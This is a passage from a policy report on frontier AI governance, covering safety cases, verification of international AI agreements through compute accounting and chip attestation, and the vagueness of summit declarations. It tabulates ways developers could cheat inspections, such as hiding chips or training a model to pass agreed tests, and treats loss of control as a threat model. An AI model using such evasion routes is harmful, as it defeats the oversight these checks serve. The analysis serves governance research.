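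OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions, which makes the process somewhat less dependent on the managers who want the model.

On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers have to show sufficient safeguards before they build systems beyond agreed limits (News, *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, 2026). Common standards would let a cautious company slow down without losing ground to its rivals. The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την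 υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), outsiders can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published, and the proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits. OpenAI has therefore accepted that developers should carry the burden of proof, but it has not said who would judge whether their safeguards are sufficient.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people who prepared it had missed the danger and treated the case as paperwork, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with decades of service was safe anyway.

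Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued more generally in 2011 that engineers who have to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it isn't. Drawing on her work, Clymer and colleagues add that the people who assess a safety case may not notice what its writers left out. For example, an assessor could check an entire argument about brakes without realising that nobody had considered the risk of fire.

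Haddon-Cave suggested replacing safety cases with "risk cases" so that assessors would concentrate on what could go wrong. Clymer and colleagues would use both. An independent team would write a risk case against the system, and the regulator would hear both sides, as in a trial. They want at least as much expert effort to go into the risk case as into the safety case, and suggest that regulators fund the opposing team. In the chatbot example, the opposing team would look for what is missing from the biologists' list, which the company has little reason to do itself.

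The review of DeepMind's case is encouraging evidence for this reply. Six people working part-time found that a central term in the argument was undefined and that one premise had little support. They needed little help from DeepMind, but they could not have done the review if the company had kept its case secret. The review came out in April 2026, long after the model's public release, so it did not affect that release.

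Another reply is that developers already rely on these arguments without writing them down. A company that releases a model after reassuring tests assumes that the tests cover the danger and that users won't find better methods than the testers did. Writing these assumptions down doesn't make them true, but it lets critics challenge them. The evidence that safety cases make systems safer is limited. Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but many practitioners earn their living from this work.

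The criticism is strongest when the same company writes and judges the safety case, which is roughly how AI developers use safety cases today. The managers who can veto a run under OpenAI's September guidelines, for example, all work for OpenAI. Having a regulator who could reject a safety case, and who also had a well-funded risk case to read, would address much of this criticism. The regulator would still miss any danger that neither case's writers had thought of.

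### Grades for safety cases

These grades are based on the assumption that an authority must accept the safety case before the developer trains or uses the system, as the scientists in Venice wanted. Without that rule, a safety case provides information but doesn't determine whether the developer may proceed.

| Threat model | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Prevents | The model stays unreleased until the developer can show that misuse is unlikely enough |
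| Accident | Prevents | A case for a particular use has to cover malfunctions in that use |
| Active loss of control | Prevents | Doubts about a model's behaviour count against release |
| Gradual loss of control | Misses | Each system can pass while people hand over more and more decisions |
| Runaway AI research | Prevents | Works if the developer needs a case before training and internal use |
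| Concentration of power | Misses | A system that obeys its owner can pass |

Safety cases are the first measure in this report that can prevent accidents, and the railway and nuclear industries adopted them for that purpose. A hospital that had to show its AI agent was safe on its wards would have to explain how it would catch a test result the agent had invented. This applies only to a safety case for a particular use. The Venice framework concentrates on red lines, so a developer could satisfy it without discussing hospitals.

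The burden of proof matters most for active loss of control, because evidence that a very capable model will behave well is likely to stay inconclusive. A developer who must prove safety cannot release a model on inconclusive evidence. The main risk is that an authority under pressure accepts a weak argument, perhaps because a rival country is about to release a similar model.

For runaway research, the timing of the safety case matters most. OpenAI's September guidelines apply before training, which is early enough, but they leave out the internal use of finished models, where the research would speed up. OpenAI's November review process covers some of that use. A safety case takes months to write and review properly, so if AI systems produced a new model every few weeks, the developer would have to slow down or accept much less thorough arguments.

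## Verifying that agreements are kept

A developer can use a safety case to convince a regulator that its system is safe. If two countries promise to require safety cases from their developers, each needs a way to check whether the other is keeping the promise.

The consensus documents use "verification" in two senses. In the glossary of the 2026 Singapore text, Casper and Mindermann define it as justifying or guaranteeing that a system meets its specification. Elsewhere in the same text, they use the word for checking across borders that others keep their safety commitments. Only the second kind of verification is among the six recurring measures. The two checks can give different results, for example if a model behaves exactly as designed but its developer trained it with more computation than a treaty allows.

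### What an inspector would check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts a framework from nuclear inspection. An inspector first checks a developer's declarations about how it made its models and whether they have the properties the rules require. The inspector then looks for anything the developer left out, both in the data centres it has declared and in any it has hidden. A developer that wants to cheat will pick the easiest of these four checks to get past, so the system is only about as good as its weakest check.

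| Claim | Evidence | A way to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| We trained the model with 10^25 operations | Number of chips, running time, power readings | Leave some chips out |
| Our chips are in Norway | Signed replies to timed messages | Steal a chip's secret key and reply from elsewhere |
| The model on sale is the one that passed the tests | Matching digital fingerprints | Run another model on chips that produce no fingerprints |
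| The model took the agreed tests | Signed record from a data centre that both sides control | Train the model to pass those tests |

The location check relies on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within 10 milliseconds, it can be at most 1,500 kilometres away.

Inspectors could collect some of this evidence by visiting data centres. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that such access can often substitute for technical methods that don't exist yet. But inspectors can't tell by looking at the computers whether they are training a forbidden model or forecasting the weather. To find out, inspectors would need access to code and data that the owner wants to keep secret.

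Checking cloud records is less intrusive. A cloud company knows how many chips each customer rented and for how long, because it bills them for the use. But no outside company has such records for a developer that owns its data centres, and a government could order a domestic cloud company to falsify its records.

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would let chips supply evidence about compliance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) discusses mechanisms that could report what a chip has computed, which other chips it is connected to and where it is, as well as chips that work only with a valid licence.

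### How an attestation works

An attestation is a signed statement from a piece of hardware about what it has computed. Suppose the United States and China agreed that developers must test every model above 10^25 training operations for weapons knowledge before release, and a Chinese inspector wants to check an American company. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, outline a scheme that, with some standard details filled in, would work like this:

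1. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip and publishes a matching public key. Only the chip can produce its signature, but anyone can check it.
2. When the chip starts, it confirms that its control software is the version both countries have reviewed.
3. During training, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the model and the code. This is a short string that would change if a single parameter changed, and nobody can reconstruct the model from it.
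4. The chip signs a statement with the fingerprint, the number of operations and a random number that the inspector has just sent. The random number stops the company from reusing an old statement.
5. The inspector checks the signature with the public key.
6. The company sends the encrypted model to a neutral data centre that both countries built and guard. Computers there recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that it is the same model, run the inspector's secret tests, and release only the results.

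If everything works, the inspector learns whether the model passed without seeing it, and the company doesn't see the tests.

The inspector now has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the company's word. Anyone with copies of the secret keys can forge statements, so a Chinese inspector would depend on the honesty of an American company such as Nvidia, and an American inspector on that of Huawei. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody can check the full structure of a finished leading-edge chip without destroying it, so neither inspector could confirm the manufacturer's honesty by examining the chip.

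The chip must also resist tampering by its owner, who may keep it for years in a locked building. Lorry drivers have similar access to their recorders, and some tamper with them. O'Gara and colleagues list protecting chips against well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, among the unsolved problems.

According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a provider can keep a model's declared size but choose parameters that reduce the calculation to that of a much smaller model, and a cryptographic proof that the calculation was correct would still be valid. A country that had promised another access to its best model could use this method to provide a weaker one.

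An alternative is to put the recording device in the network cables between the chips. The device doesn't need the most advanced manufacturing, so the two countries could make it together in an older factory and inspect each other's work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) contains a schematic design for such a device, which would capture the traffic into and out of a cluster so that it could be checked later.

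### Accounting for 10,000 chips

Compute accounting means checking that a developer's declared activities add up to what its chips could have done. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100. In practice, chips achieve only part of their top speed, say 40%. Thirty days have 2.59 million seconds, so the total is

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.59 million ≈ 10^25 operations.

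The EU's notification threshold is 10^25 operations. An inspector who knows only the number of chips and the running time can't tell whether the developer reached it, because the total also depends on utilisation. At 35% utilisation, these chips would perform about 9 × 10^24 operations in the month, and at full speed 2.6 × 10^25. The inspector can still be certain that they did not train a model with 10^26 operations that month.

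The limits proposed for an international agreement differ by a factor of 1,000 across the eight proposals compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The table below adds the thresholds in existing laws and shows how long the same data centre would need to reach each limit.

| Operations | Source of the limit | Days at 40% | Days at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Ban proposed by Aaron Scher and others | 3 | 1 |
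| 10^25 | EU notification rule | 29 | 12 |
| 10^26 | California and New York laws | 289 | 116 |
| 10^27 | Bans proposed by Andrea Miotti and others, and by Anthony Aguirre | 2,894 | 1,157 |

Power meters could reduce the uncertainty about utilisation, since a busy chip draws more electricity than an idle one. If they let the inspector estimate the monthly total of operations to within 10%, the developer could still hide 10^24 operations in the margin of error. That is enough for a forbidden training run under the strictest proposal, but only a thousandth of what a forbidden run would take under the loosest.

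Better algorithms would let developers train dangerous models without exceeding a limit on computation. If the computation needed to train an equally capable model fell to a third each year, a developer would need only a ninth of the original amount after two years. Inspectors would accurately measure a total far below the limit, even though the model was as dangerous as one that used to exceed it. To prevent this, the parties would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring smaller data centres under inspection.

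### The data centres nobody declared

Smaller data centres are also harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten, of the non-profit Existential Risk Observatory, estimate that 10,000 H100-type chips draw about 10 megawatts. A data centre of that size needs large cooling equipment, which stands out on a small building. With 1,000 chips, the cooling looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test they cite, a program searching satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones.

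So the 10,000-chip data centre is about the smallest that outsiders could expect to spot. After two years of the algorithmic progress assumed above, a developer would need only about 1,100 chips for the same model. Even without better algorithms, 1,000 chips can do the same work in ten months. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that their size limit comes from a single public analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But the limit also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the building.

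Records of chip sales help with verification, but they have gaps. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. These probably have many owners, but a single developer with all of them in one place could perform 10^25 operations in about seven hours.

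### Which methods are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The three that rely on people need little new technology, but it is unclear how well they would work. The success of a whistleblower programme, for example, depends on how many employees know about a violation and how loyal they are. It will probably be possible to circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

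Harack and colleagues rate whether whole agreements could be verified today and after five years of serious effort. They consider rules for computations in data centres unverifiable today but verifiable after that effort. Their rating for detecting and responding to emergencies in computing rises from "no" to "maybe", and their rating for AI-enabled weapons rises only from "very limited" to "limited".

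The two surveys, both published in July 2025, agree on most points, partly because they share an author, Miles Brundage, and draw on much of the same literature. They are cautious in different ways. Harack and colleagues assume that algorithms will improve quickly and that developers will be able to spread training over many small sites. Baker and colleagues cover only the use of thousands of chips over several months, which is easier to check.

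| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers, interviews, intelligence | Usable now | Unclear how often they would catch a violation |
| Visits to data centres | Usable now | Expose secrets |
| Satellite images | Usable now above about 10 megawatts | Small or disguised sites |
| Security features in current chips | On some leading chips | Not proven against attacks by states |
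| Devices in the network | Months of focused work, according to Harack and colleagues | No proven device |
| New functions inside chips | Several years | Old chips lack them, and rivals may distrust the maker |

The estimate of months for network devices now looks optimistic. Sixteen months later, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* reports that a recent blueprint for verifying frontier training still lists taps that can run at full network speed as an open problem. However, Harack and colleagues assumed a focused effort, and the published work on these devices still consists largely of designs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model also still needs research. No prototype exists for a system in which several countries must approve a training run before it can start.

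### Why states have not adopted it

Proposals for verification predate the summits. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) proposed security hardware and precise measurement of computing power so that developers could prove their claims. The IDAIS scientists first asked for audits in their Beijing statement, then for research into verification methods in Venice. In Shanghai, they called for red lines that others could verify. A year later, Casper and Mindermann cited both 2025 surveys when they listed hardware-enabled mechanisms as a recurring research priority.

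The surveys are not independent of the scientists' proposal. Harack and colleagues cite the Venice statement as a reason for their work, and one of them, Isabella Duan, works for the Safe AI Forum, which runs IDAIS. Several others, including Ben Bucknall and Fazl Barez, contributed to the 2026 Singapore text.

However, support for the research extends beyond this group. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, but they want the United States to speed up work on verification. Supporting research is easy because it commits nobody to a treaty, and people who disagree about whether inspections will work can all want to find out.

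A government that adopted verification would have to let a rival examine its most valuable technology. The same chips may serve a chatbot and an intelligence agency on the same day, and Harack and colleagues treat the conflict between transparency and security as the central political problem. This conflict explains the delay in adopting verification better than a lack of technical readiness does. If physical inspections can often replace missing technology, two determined governments could start with inspectors.

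A more basic problem is that governments have not agreed on a limit for training runs or on tests that every developer must pass, so there is little to verify. Harack and colleagues argue that the lack of agreements and the difficulty of verification reinforce each other, since states won't accept limits if they can't check that others obey them. They cite the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which became possible partly because of new ways to verify missiles.

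The United States and China made their promises about human control of nuclear weapons and military AI without solving the problem of verification. Harack and colleagues expect verification to remain hardest for weapons. Both governments could sign because these promises required little of them, and probably because neither expected to be checked. Their new incident channel doesn't require verification either, since each side decides what to report. The regular dialogue they agreed on in September 2026 would be an obvious place to discuss inspections, but there is no sign yet that they have committed to any.

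### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, about 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that automated research could advance AI beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it, and that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

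The letter asks for the ability to slow down, a much smaller request than a slowdown, which helps explain how so many people could sign it. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree about what should come next. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI doesn't know what form the tools should take.

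A limit on the pace of automated research would be harder to verify than a cap on training runs. The same model, on the same chips, may design experiments for its developer and answer customers' questions. Chip counts and power readings would look alike in both cases, so an inspector would need to know what the model was working on. Harack and colleagues consider this kind of rule about computations unverifiable today.

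*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) suggests that the United States could start without an international agreement, by adopting domestic rules and extending them to other countries later. It argues that this would also slow Chinese developers, because they learn from American models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six or seven months behind, and that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if it couldn't follow American work closely. On those figures, a complete American stop might preserve the lead for about a year. A longer stop would need China's participation, and each side would then have to verify that the other was complying.

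### Proposals for a verified halt

The most demanding proposals would stop the training of the most powerful models. In the version by Scher and others that Koopmanschap and Barten use as their template, countries declare their AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras watch the sites, sensors record power use and network traffic, and inspectors rerun some of the declared work to check the results. If inspectors can't establish what some of the chips are doing, the operator switches those chips off, and inspectors confirm that they stay off.

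A complete halt on the use of chips is much easier to verify than a limit, because a chip without power can't train anything. An inspector can confirm that the power is off without seeing any code, so the owner's secrets are safe. But a halt also stops every useful service on those chips, so states are more likely to accept rules that let ordinary work continue. Verifying those rules requires technology that is still unfinished.

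Inspectors would also have to keep new chips from disappearing, which is easier than finding old ones because few companies can make them. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that advanced AI chips need, and one firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest circuits. Governments could halt production at these points if they had to.

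The strictest proposal would monitor groups of as few as 16 H100 chips. At 40% utilisation, 16 chips would need about five years to reach the proposed limit of 10^24 operations, so the rule leaves a wide margin. But 16 chips draw only about 16 kilowatts, too little for a satellite to detect. A treaty with such a low monitoring threshold would depend on honest declarations at the start and on whistleblowers afterwards.

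Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should happen after an inspector finds a violation. If a country discovered that its rival had secretly trained a forbidden model, it might resume its own training the same day, ending the agreement. An agreement to halt training would deter cheating only if the parties had settled beforehand on a response that hurt the violator more than the secret model helped it.

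### What verification does against each threat

The grades assume an agreement between the leading AI countries that limits large training runs and requires tests before release.

| Threat model | Grade | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misuse | Informs | Inspectors can check that developers tested a model and kept its safeguards |
| Accident | Misses | Most accidents involve permitted systems in ordinary use |
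| Active loss of control | Informs | Each side can see whether the other is building a model that both promised not to build |
| Gradual loss of control | Misses | Governments can obey every limit while they hand over decisions |
| Runaway AI research | Informs | Developers can hold back if they know that their rivals are doing so |
| Concentration of power | Informs | Rivals may notice a secret build-up of computing power |

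Verification could help most against runaway research, because much of the danger comes from each developer's fear of falling behind. Trustworthy evidence that competitors had slowed down would weaken that fear. Thresholds and safety cases don't provide such evidence when each country judges its own companies.

The grade for misuse covers only what developers do. Criminals with an open-weight or stolen model may need just a few chips, far below the scale that Baker and colleagues consider. Verification can't detect this misuse, but it can show whether a developer in another country ran the required tests before releasing the model.

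The "informs" rating is most doubtful for concentration of power. Outsiders might see that a government had doubled its computing power, but they would learn little about how it used its models. Inspections could even make the problem worse. Baker and colleagues warn that verification without restraint could centralise information and power, and O'Gara and colleagues worry about surveillance.

Chips that cannot run without a licence would raise the grades for active loss of control and runaway research to "prevents", because a forbidden training run would never start. They would also let whoever issued the licences switch off other people's AI. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any shutdown. A president would then need other governments' consent to cripple a rival's data centres, but the same rule would let a government block the shutdown of its own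 dangerous model.

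## Whether the measures recur because they are vague

The shared measures may recur because they are vague. Few commitments in the consensus documents are specific enough for an inspector to identify a violation. Governments that disagree about what to require can still agree that developers should test their models if the text doesn't specify which models, which tests, or what happens after a bad result. If this is why the measures recur, their recurrence is poor evidence that they work.

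### Four questions

A precise measure specifies who must act, what triggers the duty, by what standard others can judge the result, and what happens to someone who doesn't comply. "Schools should practise evacuation" specifies only who must act, while "Every head teacher must hold a drill each term and empty the building within four minutes, or the inspector will close the school" specifies all four.

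New York's rule on safety frameworks is fairly precise, since it specifies who must publish, from when, on which subjects and with what penalties. It is still lenient, because developers may choose thresholds that their models are unlikely to reach.

The table below gives a measure one point for each question that the text answers clearly enough for two outsiders to agree on the answer. To be fair to the documents, it uses a strong text from each family. The Seoul company commitments are the most detailed summit text, and the Venice statement is the only one from IDAIS that mentions all six measures.

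| Measure | Seoul company commitments | IDAIS-Venice | Singapore Consensus 2026 | *International AI Safety Report* 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 2 (who, trigger) | 1 (who) | 0 | 0 |
| Thresholds and red lines | 1 (who) | 1 (who) | 0 | 0 |
| Frameworks or registration | 3 (who, trigger, standard) | 1 (who) | 0 | 0 |
| Incident reporting | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Safety cases | absent | 1 (who) | 0 | 0 |
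| Verification | absent | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total out of 24** | 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros on the right come from the type of document, since nobody can break a research priority or a description. The two columns on the left are the real test, and both texts score badly there, with neither specifying consequences for any measure.

The pledge to publish frameworks scores highest. In the text from the UK government, the companies accept a deadline and promise to include examples of intolerable situations. Anyone could check this at the deadline. The pledge on testing is looser. The companies promise to assess risks before deployment, but they need to consider outside evaluators' results only "as appropriate", and must explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part. Thresholds get a single point because each company picks its own, so a reader can't tell from the text when the duty to hold back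 a model begins.

Some of these scores are debatable. A generous reader could give the Venice wording on safety cases three points instead of one because it mentions both a trigger and a standard, but it defines neither.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits are the best place to look for a tradeoff between how many endorsers a text has and how precise it is, because one series produced four texts with very different numbers of endorsers. In *For People, Planet, and Progress*, Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) counted how often each text refers to AI safety. Their counts seem to include the word "safe", since the Bletchley text reaches 15 only if three uses of that word are included.

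| Summit | Endorsers of the main text | References to safety | Strongest passage on dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | 15 | Developers have a particularly strong responsibility for safety, including through testing |
| Seoul, 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | 14 | Ministers, in a separate text, plan to propose risk thresholds before the next summit |
| Paris, 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | 6 | Governments note the earlier voluntary commitments |
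| New Delhi, 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | 0 | Governments recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures" |

References to safety disappeared as the number of endorsers rose from Bletchley to New Delhi, with Seoul only slightly out of order, but four cases are weak evidence that the two are related. If they were unrelated, their rankings would still line up at least this well about one time in six. Both also changed over time, so anything else that changed between 2023 and 2026 could explain the pattern.

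The governments in New Delhi were careful to promise nothing. Their declaration, as reproduced by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, contains the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety", "risk" or "governance". The Bletchley declaration is also non-binding but doesn't contain "voluntary". In the New Delhi declaration's three-sentence section on secure and trusted AI, the governments call secure AI foundational to trust, recognise the value of voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation", and recognise a shared platform of tools. The text doesn't require anyone to evaluate a model, report an incident or allow verification, so it would score zero on all six measures.

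The rest of the declaration is more concrete, though no more binding. The governments took note of a charter on access to AI resources, a collection of successful uses of AI that others can copy, and a playbook for training workers. According to Singh and colleagues, a working group on safe and trusted AI had proposed an "AI Safety Commons" for testing and evaluation. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons", which is probably the same project under a name that more governments could accept.

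Comparing texts from the same summit removes some of the confusion, because the host and year stay the same. In a separate meeting with ten AI companies at Bletchley, leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a statement on testing, which appears in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). Singh and colleagues describe it as an agreement that states would test the next generation of models before deployment, which goes well beyond the main declaration. China and India signed the declaration but were not in the smaller group. New Delhi looks similar, since about 90 countries and organisations took note of the charter on AI resources in the declaration, but only 25 endorsed the charter itself.

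Seoul is the exception. In the texts published by the Australian government, the ministers' statement has more signatories than the leaders' declaration but is more specific. So a larger group can write a more specific text, at least if China is not in the group and the negotiators are ministers rather than heads of government.

Hosts and American policy also changed between the summits. India wanted to discuss the spread of AI in poorer countries, and its guests came partly for that. In the United States, a new administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit, refused to sign there, and then signed in New Delhi a year later. Vagueness about safety doesn't explain that difference, because the Paris text required nothing on safety either. But the Paris text, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), affirmed human rights, gender equality and the avoidance of market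 concentration, and all three are missing from the New Delhi text. The United States may have signed in New Delhi because it found less to object to.

According to Singh and colleagues, Britain refused to sign the Paris statement partly because it found the text unclear about global governance and too weak on national security. It then endorsed the New Delhi text, which has even less on both. It probably accepted the vaguer text because refusing a second time would have been awkward.

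The governments in New Delhi may also have written down fairly accurately what most of them care about. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes the more than 1,500 written submissions made before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank building up their own AI capacity first, and most other groups put safety first. On this reading, the governments in New Delhi agreed on something other than safety, instead of weakening an agreement on safety.

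### The two company commitments in New Delhi

At the same summit, thirteen AI companies signed a separate text, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which contains two promises. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, as well as Indian participants such as Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani.ai and Soket, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*.

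They will publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, so that officials and researchers can study the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. For example, a company might report what share of its Indian users' conversations concern bookkeeping, and whether that share grew over the year. They will also test their models better in languages and cultures that developers have neglected. A company could test whether its chatbot answers a question about fever as well in Marathi as in English.

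Both promises are narrow enough that an outsider can check whether a company has published usage statistics or results in Marathi. But the text is non-binding and leaves companies "flexibility" in their choice of tools and methods, according to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* (2026). One company could run 50 questions in three languages and another 5,000 in thirty, and both would have kept the testing promise. Of the four questions, the commitments settle who must act and, in part, by what standard.

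In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the multilingual promise a clear but non-binding requirement and credit years of research and advocacy for it. The promise also requires little extra of companies. A company that wants Indian customers has commercial reasons to test in Indian languages, and Anthropic had already been publishing statistics on how people use Claude since early 2025.

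The commitments show that AI companies can agree on specific actions in a year when governments promised nothing on safety, but neither action concerns the threats that the six measures address. Multilingual testing could reduce accidents, such as wrong medical advice in Marathi. It would also help against misuse if companies tested whether a model refuses dangerous requests in every language, but the published descriptions of the promise concern performance and access, not refusals.

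According to Fortune, Stuart Russell thought it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all and hoped binding agreements would follow. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute was less pleased, saying that people in the corridors had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control with more urgency than ever, but that none of this reached the official outcome.

### Other reasons for the same list

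In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein described "incompletely theorised agreements", in which people who disagree about deep principles still agree on what to do in a particular case. He thought such agreements were often possible. Two judges may both uphold a speeding fine, one because it deters others and the other because the driver deserves it, and neither has to convince the other. Sunstein thought this was how courts and societies with deep disagreements manage to reach decisions.

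The shared measures could recur for a similar reason. People who worry about terrorists, people who worry about AI escaping control and people who only want reliable products can all support testing before release. If that is why the measures recur, the agreement would be an achievement, because people would have reached it despite disagreeing about which threat is real.

But Sunstein also pointed out that people can agree on an abstract principle while disagreeing about the cases it covers. Almost everyone thinks murder is wrong, but many disagree about whether euthanasia is murder. The agreement on testing looks more like this. Someone worried about terrorists wants to test a model's knowledge of viruses, while someone worried about escape wants to test how it behaves when there is no sign that it is being watched. Both call for testing, but they disagree once they have to choose a test.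 The Beijing red line on replication has the same problem, since three reasonable tests of it would each give it a different meaning. The pledge to publish frameworks fits Sunstein's more hopeful case better, since everyone could agree to post a document by a particular date.

Another explanation is that the measures are useful against many threats. A rough check is to count how many of the six threat models each measure was rated "prevents" or "informs" on.

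| Measure | Threats covered | Endorsements in eleven documents | What it needs besides a willing developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluations | 3 | 6 | Little |
| Thresholds and red lines | 3 | 5 | Little, if the developer sets them |
| Frameworks or registration | 3 or 4 | 5 | Little for a framework, an office for a register |
| Incident reporting | 3 | 2 | An office that receives and acts on reports |
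| Safety cases | 4 | 2 | A regulator able to judge them |
| Verification | 4 | 2 | Access to a rival's data centres |

Usefulness may explain why these six measures are on the list, but it doesn't explain their order. Safety cases cover more threats than testing does and can prevent harm, while testing can only provide information, yet safety cases have a third as many endorsements. The order matches cost much better, as the right-hand column shows.

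The Seoul text also weakens the suspicion that measures recur because they are vague. Its popular measures have the more exact wording, and the unpopular ones are missing. The companies could make an exact promise to publish a framework because they kept control of what it would say. A better explanation seems to be that popular measures place little burden on signatories, and vague wording is one of several ways to keep that burden low.

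### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Laws have to fix the details that declarations leave open, so they show whether the agreement survives. Agreement on frameworks has survived well, and California and New York require identical documents. Legislators also agree on requiring incident reporting, but they differ on what counts as an incident and how fast to report it. Being easy to agree to can't be the only reason incident reporting recurs, since governments that had never endorsed it at a summit later wrote it into law.

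Testing has done worse. The EU's code of practice calls on developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and rules out any mandatory licence. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't directly mention testing or say what the government should do with the access, beyond deciding which models it covers. Testing is the most widely endorsed measure in the table, but it is also the one on which the two largest Western jurisdictions have diverged most about whether developers have any duty. Few laws include safety cases or verification, so it is too early to apply this test to them.

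If documents are vague because many signatories have to agree on them, the IDAIS statements, signed by a few dozen scientists with no government to answer to, should be more exact than a text signed by 28 countries. They are more exact about consequences, since governments at the summits have proposed nothing as severe as the shutdowns that the scientists demanded in Oxford. But they are no more exact about triggers, which they describe with words such as "unduly" and "substantially", and the Venice statement scores below the company commitments in the table above. Having few signatories evidently isn't enough to make a document exact. It's easier to be exact about a task you have to do yourself, and the companies were writing about their own next steps while the scientists were writing about other people's.

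A cheap experiment that nobody appears to have tried would test Sunstein's explanation directly. Twenty signatories of different documents could consider the same ten cases, such as the Medicare breach or a model that copies itself when told to, and say whether a developer should have to report each one or stop. If they mostly agreed while giving different reasons, they would have the kind of agreement Sunstein admired. If they split on half the cases, they would have agreed only on the documents' wording.

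### Vague first steps

Diplomats can reasonably answer complaints about vague texts by saying that exact ones often start out vague. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) defends the Seoul commitments as a base on which companies and countries can build a consensus, though it notes that only one Chinese developer of advanced models had signed. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, officials from Singapore likewise say the Singapore Consensus will change with the technology.

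The best precedent is the protection of the ozone layer. In the Vienna Convention of March 1985, governments promised to take "appropriate measures" and to cooperate on research, but they did not limit any chemical. The convention would score one point on the four questions, for naming the parties. Two and a half years later, in the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to freeze their use of the main ozone-depleting chemicals at 1986 levels and then halve it by the end of the 1990s. They also restricted trade with countries that stayed out. Later amendments turned the cuts into a ban.

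Governments had advantages in moving from the Vienna Convention to the Montreal Protocol that they lack with AI. They could count tonnes of a few chemicals made by a small number of companies, and substitutes were within reach. Two months after the convention, scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica, and the alarm helped the talks. The governments had also asked for a protocol by 1987, so the vague convention came with a target date for a more specific agreement.

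The ministers in Seoul also set a date for their thresholds, but the date passed without any thresholds. Vague treaties have stayed vague before. In the Kellogg-Briand Pact of 1928, more than sixty countries eventually renounced war as an instrument of national policy, without agreeing on what counted as self-defence or what to do about a breach, and the Second World War began eleven years later.

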